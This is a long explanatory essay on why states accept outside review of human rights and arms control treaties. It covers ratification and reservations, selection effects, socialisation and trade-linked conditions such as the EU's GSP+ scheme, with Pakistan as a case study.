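# Why states accept external review of human rights and arms control commitments

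## What external review asks of a state, and why accepting it is puzzling

External review is any procedure in which an outside body or government examines whether a state keeps a commitment. The commitment may concern how a government treats its own people, as in the human rights treaties that most states have joined since the Second World War, or what weapons it builds and holds, as in arms control agreements. Arms control specialists usually speak of verification, the collection and assessment of evidence about whether a party keeps an agreement. In most cases, a state comes under review only if its government agrees, though the UN Security Council imposed inspectors on Iraq in 1991. Many governments agree even though review limits their freedom of action and can expose wrongdoing or military secrets. Their reasons matter for artificial intelligence too, because any agreement between governments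 to limit AI development would raise the question of who may check compliance, and how.

### Forms of review

The mildest form of external review is self-reporting, in which the state writes the account its reviewers start from. Article 40 of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), or ICCPR, the main UN treaty on matters such as free speech and fair trial, obliges each party to report within a year of joining and again whenever the Human Rights Committee asks. The committee is a treaty body, a panel of independent experts who read the reports and question the government's delegates. A sister treaty covers economic, social and cultural rights. According to the Government of Canada (1980), it required parties to report periodically on their measures and progress, and the UN's Economic and Social Council could respond with general recommendations.

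A government loses some control once other governments can start the review. Under Article 41 of the ICCPR, a party may declare that it accepts complaints from other parties, and only states that have made the same declaration may complain. In practice, governments almost never bring such challenges, as the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik notes in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*. Governments also question one another in turn in the UN's Universal Periodic Review, but that procedure is based on a General Assembly resolution rather than a treaty.

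Individual complaint procedures let people whom the government may have wronged start a review themselves. Under the first Optional Protocol to the ICCPR, they can write to the Human Rights Committee once they have exhausted the remedies at home, but the Committee can only give its view and make recommendations. The European Convention on Human Rights goes much further, with a court whose judgments bind governments. Moravcsik counts hundreds of cases in which governments changed laws, reopened trials, paid damages or otherwise gave way. States could at first decline both individual petitions and the court's compulsory jurisdiction, but every member state later accepted them.

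The remaining forms bring outsiders onto the state's territory. Under Article 20 of the UN Convention Against Torture, the convention's committee may investigate reports of systematic torture, but its members may enter the country only if the government agrees. Routine inspections don't require the government to agree to each visit. Under Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The government knows which sites the inspectors will visit and roughly how often.

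A state that accepts inspection on demand knows even less in advance. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party request a "challenge inspection" of any site on another party's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. The treaty organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection, but only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. The inspected state may shield sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

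This ordering is rough, since a government may well find a binding judgment on one prisoner's complaint more painful than a week of inspections at a power station.

### Signing, ratifying and opting in

A government that wants to be seen joining a treaty without accepting much scrutiny can stop at several stages of the process. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980) sets the rules. Signature usually comes first. Unless the treaty makes signature binding, a state that signs can still decide not to join, but in the meantime it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

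A state that has signed a treaty becomes legally bound by ratifying it. For a treaty with many parties, this normally means depositing a document with the treaty's official keeper. According to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, the interval after signature gives governments time to seek approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A parliament can also use this time to reject a treaty that the foreign minister has signed. If the treaty allows it, a state that never signed can accede instead, with the same legal effect.

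A reservation is a state's declaration that it excludes or modifies certain treaty provisions as they apply to itself. States may attach reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they clash with its object and purpose. Other parties normally have twelve months to object, and a party that doesn't is generally considered to have accepted the reservation. So a state can ratify a treaty and still exempt itself from an article it dislikes.

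States accept additional scrutiny through optional commitments, whereas they usually use reservations to reduce their obligations. The UN General Assembly opened the ICCPR and its Optional Protocol as separate instruments, so a government can join the first without the second, and it decides separately whether to make the Article 41 declaration. Under the torture convention, Article 20 inquiries apply by default, and a state that does not want them has to opt out when it signs or ratifies.

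Each of these steps requires a separate legal act, often in a different year and under different ministers, and each exposes the state to something different. Asking only whether a state joined therefore misses these differences. In *Why Commit?*, the political scientist Beth Simmons scores states on a scale that rises from signature through ratification to the optional commitments.

### Two versions of the puzzle

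The obvious attraction of most treaties is that the other side has to keep them too. A country that raises its tariffs knows that its trading partner can do the same. Human rights treaties lack this reciprocity. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway, in *The Cost of Commitment*, asks how the Zimbabwean government's torture of its own citizens affects Denmark's national interests. It hardly does, at least materially, and Denmark could not sensibly retaliate by torturing its own citizens. A government that opens its prisons and courts to criticism receives in return only other governments' promises to treat their own people decently.

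The states that join a treaty do not seem to be simply those that already believe in it and comply with it. In Hathaway's data, about 40 per cent of the countries with the most recorded torture had ratified the torture convention, roughly the same share as among countries with no recorded torture. For the Genocide Convention, the shares were 47 per cent of the countries with the most recorded acts and 50 per cent of those with none. Recorded abuse is an imperfect guide, as Hathaway acknowledges, and a closed country's record can understate its abuses. Still, if a bad record kept states out, one would expect a wider gap.

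Scholars disagree about how much of a burden a state takes on by joining a treaty. Hathaway sorts the existing views into three. The first holds that the burden is about the same for every state, because each lets outsiders into the relation between government and citizen. The second holds that the burden grows with the distance between a state's conduct and the treaty's standard, so the worst offenders should be the last to join. The third holds that conviction matters more than the burden, but if a government's conduct reflects its convictions, this view also implies that abusive governments will mostly stay away.

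In arms control, by contrast, each side plainly gains from the other's restraint, because it does not have to match missiles that its rival does not build. But each side would gain even more by arming in secret while the other held back, so neither can put much trust in a bare promise, and both have reason to want inspectors. Yet inspectors can also learn where a country is weak, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.

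In *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements between adversaries since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. That is few, given what arms races cost. Some of the agreements provide for extensive monitoring, while others rely on self-reporting. Vaynman treats the rarity of agreements and the variation in monitoring as one problem, because the form of monitoring can decide whether a deal is worth having at all. A state may prefer an open arms race to a treaty that would let its rival cheat undetected or let the rival's officers study its defences.

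An explanation that works for either human rights or arms control may not apply to the other. A government might accept a human rights complaints procedure to avoid embarrassment before its neighbours, but that concern might have no effect on whether it shows a rival its missile sites.

### Five accounts and what each predicts

Five mechanisms recur in the literature, mostly in work on human rights. Each implies something about who joins, when, and how deeply.

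- Persuasion means that a government accepts review because someone has convinced it that review is right. The first to join should be states with firm democratic convictions and close ties to rights campaigners, they should move when the argument wins at home and not when a reward appears, and they should go deep, with optional commitments and few reservations.
- Acculturation means that a government accepts review because its peers do and conformity brings standing, whether or not anyone in office is convinced. It should produce regional waves, in which states with good and bad records alike join soon after their neighbours and go about as far as the neighbours went.
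- Coercive pressure means that stronger states use threats or penalties to make refusal costly. Weak and dependent states should join soon after a threat and concede only as much as the stronger state insists on, while powerful states keep their own freedom.
- Material inducement means that a state accepts review in return for aid, trade access or technology. The joiners should be states that want the reward, their decisions should cluster around the offer, and they should accept as much review as the donor made a condition and little more.
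- Democratic lock-in means that a new democracy accepts outside review in order to bind its successors. Recent and shaky democracies should join soon after their transition, while the old order might still return, and should prefer forms that are hard to undo, such as a court open to individual complaints.

Moravcsik, who proposed the lock-in account, compares it with its rivals by asking which governments pushed for binding review when European states negotiated their human rights convention in 1949 and 1950. Powerful democracies should have led if great powers were imposing their ideals by force or inducement, and the most established democracies should have led if conviction was spreading from the countries where it was strongest. Those expectations overlap a good deal, as he points out, so finding that an old and powerful democracy led would do little to distinguish them. The lock-in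 account makes the odd prediction that new democracies lead while established ones offer lukewarm support at best.

Moravcsik's test concerns the founding of a system, and states that join decades later may have other reasons. The accounts are hard to separate among later joiners too. Acculturation would produce a regional wave of joining, but so could neighbours persuading one another or all wanting the same trade deal. Depth and timing help distinguish these explanations, as do records of what officials said in private, where historians can access them.

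Rivals in arms control also have a simpler reason to accept review, because each must admit the other's inspectors in order to send its own.

### The selection effect

Any study that compares states under review with states outside it faces a problem that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) described for treaties in general in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. They were responding to scholars who had observed that states mostly keep their treaties, with little punishment for violators, and concluded that punishment matters little.

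Downs and colleagues reply with a story about a school board member who has cut music budgets. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the wrong notes, finds few in either, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that her orchestras, with 75 per cent fewer rehearsals, may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose what they commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating agreements that they expect to see broken, so a high rate of compliance may only show that the treaties required little.

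One needs to know a treaty's "depth of cooperation", which in practice means how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By that measure, some famous agreements were shallow. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union cut launchers but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, broadly in line with what both sides had planned. In a simple model of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent, Downs and colleagues find that two rounds of retaliation are enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, while even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut much above 37 per cent.

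They concede that some later arms treaties made real cuts without enforcement provisions, but argue that the Soviet system was disappearing anyway, so nobody can say what it would have built. This argument is stronger for the 1991 START treaty than for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

The same reasoning applies to a state's choice to accept review. In a hypothetical world of 100 states, fifty have good records, with 10 cases of abuse a year each, and fifty have poor records, with 50 cases each. Review changes no state's behaviour, but 40 of the good states accept it and only 10 of the poor ones do. The average among the 50 states under review is then (40 × 10 + 10 × 50) ÷ 50 = 18 cases, and the average among the other 50 is (10 × 10 + 40 × 50) ÷ 50 = 42. Comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that review cut abuse by more than half.

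Selection can also hide a real benefit. Suppose now that review reduces abuse by a fifth, from 10 cases to 8 in a good state and from 50 to 40 in a poor one, and that donors have pressed the poor performers to join, so that 40 of them accept along with 10 good states. The reviewed states average (10 × 8 + 40 × 40) ÷ 50 = 33.6 cases and the others average (40 × 10 + 10 × 50) ÷ 50 = 18. Comparing these averages would wrongly suggest that review increases abuse.

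In both cases the solution is to compare states with similar records, which statisticians do by controlling for past conduct. But they cannot control for what they have not measured. A government that has privately decided to stop torture may ratify a convention and release its prisoners in the same year, and a researcher comparing its conduct before and after ratification would then attribute the whole change to the convention.

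## Socialisation: accepting review because other states do

A government that joins a human rights treaty soon after its neighbours may have come to believe in the treaty or may simply dislike being the odd one out. The legal scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks built a theory on this difference in a 2004 article, *How to Influence States*. They argued that lawyers who design treaties had mostly assumed that a treaty must either force states to comply or persuade them to. *International Law and State Socialization* (Goodman and Jinks 2005) clarifies the theory's claims in response to criticism from two other scholars.

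### Persuasion and acculturation

Persuasion leads a government's officials to accept a norm on its merits. Campaigners, diplomats or UN experts argue for the norm, usually in terms chosen to appeal to the officials, who weigh the arguments and change their minds. This requires access to the people who decide and some willingness on their part to listen. Once convinced, they should act on the norm even when no outsider is watching.

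In acculturation, officials follow the example of states in a group they belong to or would like to join, often states they think of as "liberal" or "modern". Being out of step is uncomfortable and can also damage the country's reputation. Officials conform to avoid both, without asking whether the norm is right or how much money or power the state will give up. The pressure to conform grows with the group's importance, its size and how much contact the state has with it. Officials can start conforming without believing in the norm, though they may come to believe in it later.

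Goodman and Jinks call the remaining mechanism coercion, and they count rewards under it as well as punishments.

Goodman and Jinks argue that pressure and persuasion leave too much unexplained, though they do not claim that acculturation is the most effective or most important of the three. They suggest that a study of how a hundred countries wrote their constitutions would find a bewildering variety of players and institutions, yet the constitutions have grown more and more alike. Decolonisation spread as a norm against the wishes of powerful states, and powerful states are often late to adopt human rights law, which is odd if they are imposing it on weaker ones. Human rights treaties are also a natural place to look for acculturation because, as Hathaway's example of Denmark and Zimbabwe showed, ordinary reciprocity has so little effect there. Goodman and Jinks expect acculturation to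 work slowly but to produce changes that are easier to sustain than those that come from pressure or persuasion alone.

### What each mechanism implies for treaty design

Goodman and Jinks argue that treaty designers need to know which mechanism they are relying on, because different mechanisms can require conflicting rules, for example on membership. If governments respond mainly to rewards, an organisation should admit only those that already meet its standards, since the wish to join gives the others a reason to reform. If governments respond to social pressure from other members, it makes more sense to admit poor performers early and keep them, because a larger group exerts more pressure and an expelled member loses contact with it. An organisation that relies on persuasion should also include poor performers, though changing minds is harder in a large assembly.

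A treaty that depends on penalties needs precise obligations because they make a breach easier to prove. Precise obligations also give officials specific terms to consider and object to. Vague obligations suit acculturation at first because governments can join without much thought, but they give members less to copy.

The mechanisms also need different kinds of monitoring. Penalties require reviewers who can catch violators, and persuasion requires discussion, such as experts going through a report with the officials responsible. Acculturation depends most on states being able to see one another conform. Goodman and Jinks point out that holdouts learn from each public commitment that opposition to the norm is shrinking. By the same logic, they might conclude from a long published list of violators that breaking the rules is normal.

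A designer who counts on acculturation would therefore lean towards wide membership and fairly mild review, but those conditions also make it easiest for a government to join without changing anything.

### Decoupling

Sociologists call it decoupling when a state copies the form of a commitment without changing its practice. The government ratifies the treaty and may also write new rights into the constitution, while the police carry on as before. Officials who joined because of how the country looks to others have reason to fix what others can see but little reason to retrain the police, whereas officials who joined because someone had convinced them should want to change police conduct. Goodman and Jinks therefore treat decoupling as evidence for acculturation and against persuasion.

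Decoupling, in which a state ratifies a treaty but doesn't change its practice, is weaker evidence of acculturation than it looks. A government that sincerely wants to end torture may not control its police, or may lack the money to retrain them. A government that ratified to get aid, or because it expected nobody to check, would also leave its practice alone, so decoupling doesn't show whether a state ratified because of acculturation, inducement or cynicism. Goodman and Jinks also say that acculturation can end in full acceptance of a norm. That is plausible, but it means that a change in a state's practice isn't evidence against acculturation either.

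They offer three reasons to think that shallow commitments deepen. Ratification gives local campaigners legitimacy and encourages citizens to seek redress, whatever the government intended. Leaders who praise a norm in public create expectations that are awkward to disappoint, and some come to believe what they keep saying, an effect that the philosopher Jon Elster called the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Other governments also learn that ratification alone proves little, so a state that wants the same credit later has to do more, for example by passing laws to implement the treaty. (Officials who write the reports may learn something from the work as well.)

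Goodman and Jinks's rough guess is that all this could take another twenty to forty years. In support, they cite a 2005 study by Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui, who argued that even insincere ratifications eventually improve human rights in practice. Goodman and Jinks have reservations, though, about how that study measured abuse.

### Cole's study of the two Covenants

If states join treaties for appearances, their neighbours' choices should matter a great deal for mild forms of review and less for intrusive ones, because intrusive review can reveal that a state isn't keeping its commitments. *Sovereignty Relinquished* (Cole, 2004) tested this with data on more than 130 countries from 1966 to 1999. It covered the two UN human rights Covenants of 1966 and the Optional Protocol that lets individuals file complaints under the Covenant on civil and political rights.

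He used event history analysis, which estimates how likely a state is to ratify in a given year if it has not already done so. In his model, the yearly rate of ratification is exp(βx), where x stands for the state's characteristics and β for their estimated effects. A coefficient of 0.375 means that each one-unit increase in a characteristic multiplies the rate by about 1.45. A state enters the analysis in 1966, or at independence if that came later, and leaves when it ratifies. Only parties to the civil and political Covenant can join the Protocol, so the Protocol analysis includes only them. The main models cover 110 ratifications of the economic and social Covenant, 112 of the civil and political one and 82 of the Protocol.

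Cole measured peer influence partly by counting earlier ratifications worldwide. He also sorted countries into political scientist Samuel Huntington's nine "civilisations", such as the Latin American, Islamic and Western ones, and calculated the share of each that had already joined. The percentages below, converted from Cole's coefficients, show how the yearly rate of ratification changes with each factor when the others stay fixed. "Weak" marks results significant only at the 10 per cent level, and "n.s." marks results that are not significant even at that level.

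| Factor | Economic and social Covenant | Civil and political Covenant | Optional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of own civilisation already in, 10 points higher | +15% | +16% | 0% (n.s.) |
| Ten more memberships of intergovernmental organisations | +14% | +12% (weak) | −22% |
| Years around the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights | +70% (weak) | +108% | −3% (n.s.) |
| Human rights record one step better on a five-step scale | +8% (n.s.) | +7% (n.s.) | +45% |
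| Five points more democratic on a scale from −10 to 10 | +32% | +30% | +29% (weak) |
| First three years after the fall of communism | +312% | +275% | +38% (n.s.) |

What a state's peers had done influenced whether it joined the Covenants, while its own record hardly mattered. This fits the waves of joining that acculturation predicts. But states did not follow their neighbours into accepting individual complaints under the Protocol, where their own records mattered instead.

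The results for the two Covenants are not fully independent. Of the 154 countries that had ratified either one by 2002, 134 ratified both at the same time, so most governments made a single decision about the two. Many decided separately on the Protocol, which exposed them to a real risk of adverse rulings. By April 2004, the Human Rights Committee had ruled on the merits of 452 complaints and sided with the alleged victim in 349 of them.

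The strangest result is that states belonging to more international organisations were quicker to join the Covenants but slower to join the Protocol. Cole tentatively suggests that these organisations expose abuses, that citizens with international ties are more likely to use a complaints procedure, or that experienced governments better understand what they would be signing.

The selection effect may also contribute. Only states that had already joined the civil and political Covenant could join the Protocol, and a poorly connected state that had joined the Covenant probably had some other reason to commit itself, such as conviction. The well-connected group included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and India, which had all joined the Covenant but not the Protocol by 2002.

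A bad record did not always keep a state out of the Protocol. The dictatorships of Zaire (in 1976), Equatorial Guinea (1987) and Turkmenistan (1997) each accepted both Covenants and the Protocol in a single year. Decoupling evidently extends to optional commitments, at least where citizens are too frightened to complain or don't know that they can.

Some of Cole's data are rough estimates. Scores for human rights records begin only in 1975, so he filled in the earlier years with each country's median for 1975 to 1999. He had no membership counts before 1976, so he used the 1976 figures for the preceding decade. These gaps affect the states that joined soon after the Covenants opened in 1966, and those states matter most for testing a theory of imitation.

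### Officials, embarrassment and the Genocide Convention

Only people can feel embarrassed or want to fit in, and in *Do States Socialize?* the Columbia law professor José Alvarez (2005) complains that Goodman and Jinks say little about the people who act for states. He also doubts that officials ever take serious decisions without weighing merits and drawbacks. His test case is Brian Simpson's archival history of Britain and the Genocide Convention. The British debate was more about the treaty's extradition duties than about outside scrutiny, but it left the kind of written record that studies of socialisation usually lack.

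In early 1948, Britain's Labour government held that a genocide convention was probably unnecessary, since genocide was already a crime under international law. No other state was so dismissive, and British officials began to find the position embarrassing. That December, Britain voted for the convention after the attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, warned the foreign secretary that not doing so would leave it in a minority with the Slav states and South Africa.

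Britain did not ratify the convention until 1970. The Home Office worried that foreign governments would use it to demand the extradition of political refugees. It would have accepted ratification with a reservation, but the Foreign Office's legal adviser, Gerald Fitzmaurice, thought such a reservation improper, and the two departments obstructed each other for years. By the end, supporters were arguing that Britain's prestige was at stake and that it could not remain among the last holdouts alongside South Africa. A new Labour government overruled the doubters.

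Alvarez accepts that socialisation explains a good deal of this. But in Simpson's account, departmental rivalry, stubborn individuals and lawyers' objections also played a part, and Alvarez thinks the mechanisms are hard to separate in real events, where "everything matters, at least a little bit". His objection is about historical description, not statistics. He adds that a process that takes twenty years to work on a law-abiding democracy is little use to anyone who wants results soon.

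Goodman and Jinks readily accept that what looks like the socialisation of a state is really the socialisation of particular individuals, and that case studies are needed to find out which ones and how. They concede less on the blurring of persuasion and acculturation. British officials already agreed that genocide was wrong, so nobody had to persuade them of it. They responded to the prospect of being grouped with certain other states. Goodman and Jinks say that acculturated officials do respond to costs, but to social ones such as disapproval, which they do not calculate precisely.

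The British papers support the acculturation account on the vote, when Britain's peers were nearly united and strongly influenced its decision. On ratification, the peers were divided. Canada and Australia had joined by 1952, but the United States had not, and opponents of ratification could point to that. If acculturation was at work, we would expect the pressure to weaken when the group split.

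But Shawcross's telegram also shows how hard it is to separate the motives of even one official. He predicted "severe and, I think myself, justified criticism", giving as reasons both Britain's standing and his own view that the criticism would be deserved.

### Telling imitation from conviction and from a common cause

Neighbouring states may also join a treaty at about the same time because the same outside force affected all of them. In Cole's list of dates, nine communist governments (the Soviet Union, Ukraine, Belarus, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Mongolia, Poland and Romania) joined the civil and political Covenant between 1970 and 1977. Ukraine and Belarus were Soviet republics with their own UN seats. None of the nine accepted the Protocol until Hungary did in 1988, and by 1993 all of them had. Changes in Soviet power could explain both waves, even though they look like imitation.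 Moscow had great influence over most of these governments in the 1970s, and the decline of Soviet power freed or removed them around 1990.

Cole partly accounts for this by including the first three years after communism as a separate factor, but his estimate for the Protocol is so imprecise that it is compatible with even a tripling of the rate. His other measures have a similar weakness. The worldwide count of ratifications can only rise, and it is the same for every state in a given year, so its apparent effect may be due to anything else that changed over those decades. The conference effect is really an effect of the years 1992 to 1994, when new states were also appearing across the former Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. The regional effect in Simmons's data may have the same weakness.

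A better test would compare states within the same year to see whether those with more peers already in the treaty join sooner. An even better one would use cases in which one state joins for a reason of its own, such as an unexpected change of leader, while its partners face no similar shock. If the partners then join too, imitation or persuasion is a much more likely explanation than a common cause.

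Distinguishing imitation from conviction requires evidence about conduct that other states cannot easily see. A convinced government should change its police training and secret detention rules as readily as its public declarations, sometimes before it joins any treaty. A government seeking status should concentrate on what other states notice. The two should also react differently when a respected member leaves a treaty, because the departure removes much of the social reward for staying but does not make the treaty any less right.

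Cole found that states with better records were quicker to accept individual complaints. This may reflect conviction, but a government that rarely mistreats its citizens also has little to fear from their complaints, so it could accept the procedure without believing in it.

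## Pressure and reward: accepting human rights review for trade, aid or membership

A government that neither believes in a human rights treaty nor cares what its neighbours think may still join if a stronger party makes something it wants, such as aid, market access or membership of an organisation, conditional on accepting review. Political scientists call this linkage. It can involve rewards or coercion, and the two overlap, because a country that has built factories around a low tariff will see losing it as a punishment. Governments also use linkage outside human rights, for instance when they impose sanctions over nuclear programmes.

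### When linkage should work

A little algebra helps to show what linkage requires. Suppose a government values the reward at R and could get A from another partner if it went without. Accepting review costs it C. If it accepts, it receives the reward with probability p, and if it refuses, it receives the reward anyway with probability q. Accepting is then worth pR + (1 − p)A − C, and refusing is worth qR + (1 − q)A, so the government should accept when

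(p − q)(R − A) > C.

R − A measures the stronger party's leverage, which is greatest when the reward is large and the government has few other partners who could replace it. p − q measures credibility. Even a very large reward gives the government little reason to join if it expects to receive the reward anyway. Suppose R is 100 and A is 40. If the government expects a 90 per cent chance of the reward if it joins and an 80 per cent chance if it doesn't, joining is worth only 0.1 × 60 = 6. If the chance without joining drops to 10 per cent, joining is worth 48.

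To be credible, a reward must also be tied to a visible act. Ratification is easy to see because it happens in public on a known date, whereas outsiders struggle to find out whether the police have stopped beating prisoners. But a donor that cares about the prisoners may see no reason to reward ratification alone.

### Looking for the rewards

Hathaway and several other scholars have suggested that governments ratify human rights treaties partly in the hope of aid, trade and investment. Nielsen and Simmons (2014), in *Rewards for Ratification*, checked whether ratifiers receive these rewards. They could not observe what leaders privately hoped for, but reasoned that later governments would notice if ratifiers repeatedly went unrewarded.

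They chose four commitments that seemed most likely to bring rewards: the ICCPR, its Optional Protocol, the Convention Against Torture and the optional declaration under that convention's Article 22, which lets individuals complain to its committee. If donors reward states for accepting scrutiny, joining the two complaints procedures should bring greater rewards than ratifying the treaties alone.

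For each ratification, Nielsen and Simmons examined the five years before it as background and the six years starting with the year of ratification for any reward. They compared these eleven-year windows with equally long ones in which a country did not ratify, such as 1985 to 1995, when Bolivia stayed out of the torture convention.

This comparison faces the selection effect because, before joining the torture convention, ratifiers were already richer and freer than other states, traded more and received less aid. Nielsen and Simmons therefore matched each ratification with the most similar non-ratification and used regression to adjust for the remaining differences, including differences in actual abuse. Their aid data cover 120 developing countries from 1986 to 2010, and their data on trade and investment agreements end in 2007. The main tests count only rewards from states that had already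 joined the same treaty. In the table, "n.s." marks results not significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Possible reward over six years | ICCPR | Optional Protocol | Torture convention | Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid per head | +$1.25 (n.s.) | +$1.13 (n.s.) | +$1.25 (n.s.) | −$0.66 (n.s.) |
| Chance of a preferential trade agreement | +2.5 points | n.s. | n.s. | +2.6 points |
| Chance of a bilateral investment treaty | −2.9 points | −8.7 points | n.s. | n.s. |

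The aid results offer little support for the reward theory. Nielsen and Simmons tried 448 other versions of the test and found support in only 16, which could easily be due to chance. But they did not show that no reward exists. They set $2 a head over six years as the smallest reward worth having, compared with average aid of $7.40, and could rule out a gain of that size only for Article 22. For the ICCPR, the 90 per cent confidence interval runs up to $2.74.

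The trade results are harder to dismiss. Joining the ICCPR raises the odds of a trade agreement by about 55 per cent, though from a low base, and Nielsen and Simmons doubt that leaders would ratify for so small a chance. But their estimate applies to each pair of countries, so a state with a hundred eligible partners could expect two or three extra agreements, which might well interest a trade minister. However, a single regional pact covers many pairs at once, and they found no increase in actual trade after ratification. A reward explanation would also have to account for why investment treaties became less likely, which Nielsen and Simmons find puzzling.

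They also asked officials in two countries that seemed especially likely to reward ratification. Norwegian foreign ministry officials said aid was on a "different track" from human rights treaties. A former head of the German foreign ministry's human rights department said Germany urged governments to ratify but did not offer aid in return, since ratifying a treaty and observing it were different things. The US Congress took a similar view in 1975, when it barred economic aid to governments responsible for severe abuses. It commissioned reports on how each recipient behaved rather than relying on treaty membership.

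Praise would be an easier reward to give, and Nielsen and Simmons looked for that too. Among 34,335 EU press releases from 1985 to 2010, they found 16 that praised a state for joining or carrying out a human rights treaty. They also came across 31 that criticised a state for breaking a treaty it had joined, although they were not looking for criticism. They read 151 US State Department briefings that mentioned a country around the time it ratified. Only one alluded to the ratification, and it was a complaint about Cuba. Ratifiers received no more diplomatic visits than before, and Amnesty International criticised them as often as it had before.

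So governments that join in the hope of praise will mostly be disappointed. This is weaker evidence against acculturation, because officials may join mainly to avoid standing out, as the British did when they feared being left in a minority with South Africa. Testing that would require knowing how other states treated the last holdouts, but Nielsen and Simmons compared how outsiders treated ratifiers before and after they joined.

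### A reward with written conditions

The European Union has written one such exchange into law. Its Generalised Scheme of Preferences lowers tariffs for poorer countries in three tiers. Standard members pay reduced tariffs on about two-thirds of product categories, and members of the middle tier, GSP+, pay none on a similar range. The least developed countries pay no tariffs on any goods except arms, and they do not have to ratify treaties in return.

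A 2012 regulation, which lists 27 conventions on human rights, labour, the environment and good governance, applies until the end of 2026. The European Union's *Applying a generalised scheme of tariff preferences* (2026), which became law in June, replaces it from 1 January 2027 and lists 32 conventions. Current beneficiaries must apply again by the end of 2028, but they keep their preferences while the European Commission, the EU's executive, considers their requests.

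The legal site Lexaris carries the full conditions, which are set out in Article 9. A country must have an economy that depends on a narrow range of exports. It must have ratified every listed convention, and the Commission must not have found a serious failure to implement any of them. It must also accept the conventions' reporting requirements "without reservation", promise to accept regular monitoring, publish a plan of action and cooperate with EU reviewers, who visit at least once every three years. A beneficiary therefore accepts review by both the treaty bodies and the Commission.

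A reservation disqualifies a country if the treaty forbids the reservation or if it has been found incompatible with the treaty's purpose under the treaty's own procedure. Where no such procedure exists, the EU or a qualified majority of its member states must have objected to the reservation and also refused to let the treaty take effect between them and the country. Governments often object without taking the second step, so the rule is looser than it may sound.

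If the Commission has "reasonable doubt" that a country is keeping its promises, it opens a procedure in which the country bears the burden of proof. The country has up to three months to respond, the Commission decides within another three, and a withdrawal takes effect six months after it is formally adopted. So even if the Commission acts promptly, a government has most of a year to make concessions. The European Union describes withdrawal as a last resort, though the new regulation adds a faster procedure for exceptionally grave violations.

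The EU has sometimes carried out its threat to withdraw trade preferences. It currently withholds them from Belarus entirely and from Cambodia in part, though neither country was in GSP+. Sri Lanka lost GSP+ in 2010 over its human rights record. Its government at the time preferred to go without, and the country regained the status only in 2017, after a change of government. The case suggests that a determined government can ignore the threat.

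### Pakistan's dates

Pakistan exported about €7.1 billion of goods to the EU under GSP+ in 2024, more than any other beneficiary, according to the European Commission's *Joint Report to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). It had ratified the Covenant on economic and social rights in 2008 and the ICCPR and the torture convention in 2010. It attached sweeping reservations to the ICCPR, and in one it refused to recognise the Human Rights Committee's competence under Article 40, which covers reporting. European governments objected, and in 2011 Pakistan withdrew most of the reservations, including that one. The EU granted it GSP+ status in 2014, according to the newspaper Dawn.

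Pakistan removed its refusal to be reviewed before it received a benefit that depended on review, which is roughly the order of events that inducement predicts. But other governments had also objected publicly, and acculturation relies on this kind of disapproval, so the dates alone do not show whether the benefit or the disapproval mattered more. Pakistan's limited commitment fits inducement better, since it has not joined the Optional Protocol, which GSP+ does not require.

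Pakistan started reporting about five years late, after the trade benefit had begun. According to the GSP Hub, an EU-backed information site, its report on economic and social rights was due in 2010 and arrived in 2015, and its report on torture was due in 2011 and arrived in 2016.

The next reports were also late, but by less. Pakistan sent its torture report thirteen months after the deadline and its economic and social report eleven months after. The GSP Hub's *GSP convention compliance database on Pakistan* lists 28 July 2020 as the deadline for its ICCPR report and 16 June 2022 as the submission date. Pakistan submitted the torture report the same day, and an EU monitoring mission visited that month. The timing may be a coincidence, but it looks as if the government was catching up on overdue reports before the mission arrived.

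Pakistan's state news agency, APP, gave a more flattering account of the country's record in July 2026. According to its article *EU GSP Plus report endorses Pakistan’s economic progress, broad institutional reforms*, Pakistan had "complied with UN reporting timelines". But the country's economic and social report, due in June 2022, reached the UN in May 2023, within the 2023 to 2025 period the EU was assessing.

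Pakistan still has its EU trade preferences, although its conduct has changed less than its laws and rules. The European Commission credits Pakistan with narrowing the scope of the death penalty and adopting rules to implement its Anti-Torture Act. But the same EU assessment describes rising enforced disappearances and extrajudicial killings, as the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported in *EU Report Raises Rights Concerns As Pakistan Reaps Billions In Trade Benefits*. Willy Fautré, who directs the campaign group Human Rights Without Frontiers, called an earlier EU report on Pakistan a "big joke" because he saw no progress from year to year, according to 9DASHLINE's *Preferential tariffs but unmet promises*.

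### Membership and trade agreements

EU membership is a bigger reward than any tariff cut and has no close substitute. Since 1993, candidates have had to show that their institutions guarantee democracy, the rule of law and human rights, and any existing member can veto their entry. Turkey signed both UN human rights Covenants in 2000, the year after the EU recognised it as a candidate, and ratified them in 2003, while it was trying to open membership talks.

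Turkey's timing fits linkage, but the treaty records of several EU members do not. Hungary, Poland, Bulgaria and Romania ratified the ICCPR in the 1970s under communist governments, decades before they joined the EU in 2004 or 2007. Accession may have affected their courts and police, but it cannot explain why they joined that treaty.

Trade agreements can carry human rights conditions too. In a 2005 article, *Trading Human Rights*, Emilie Hafner-Burton distinguished agreements that tie market access to human rights from those that mention rights only in general terms. Using data on 177 countries from 1972 to 2002, she found that repression often eased in states that joined agreements with binding conditions, but not consistently in those that joined the other kind. Her study examined how governments treated people, not whether they accepted review. The selection effect may also account for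 part of her result.

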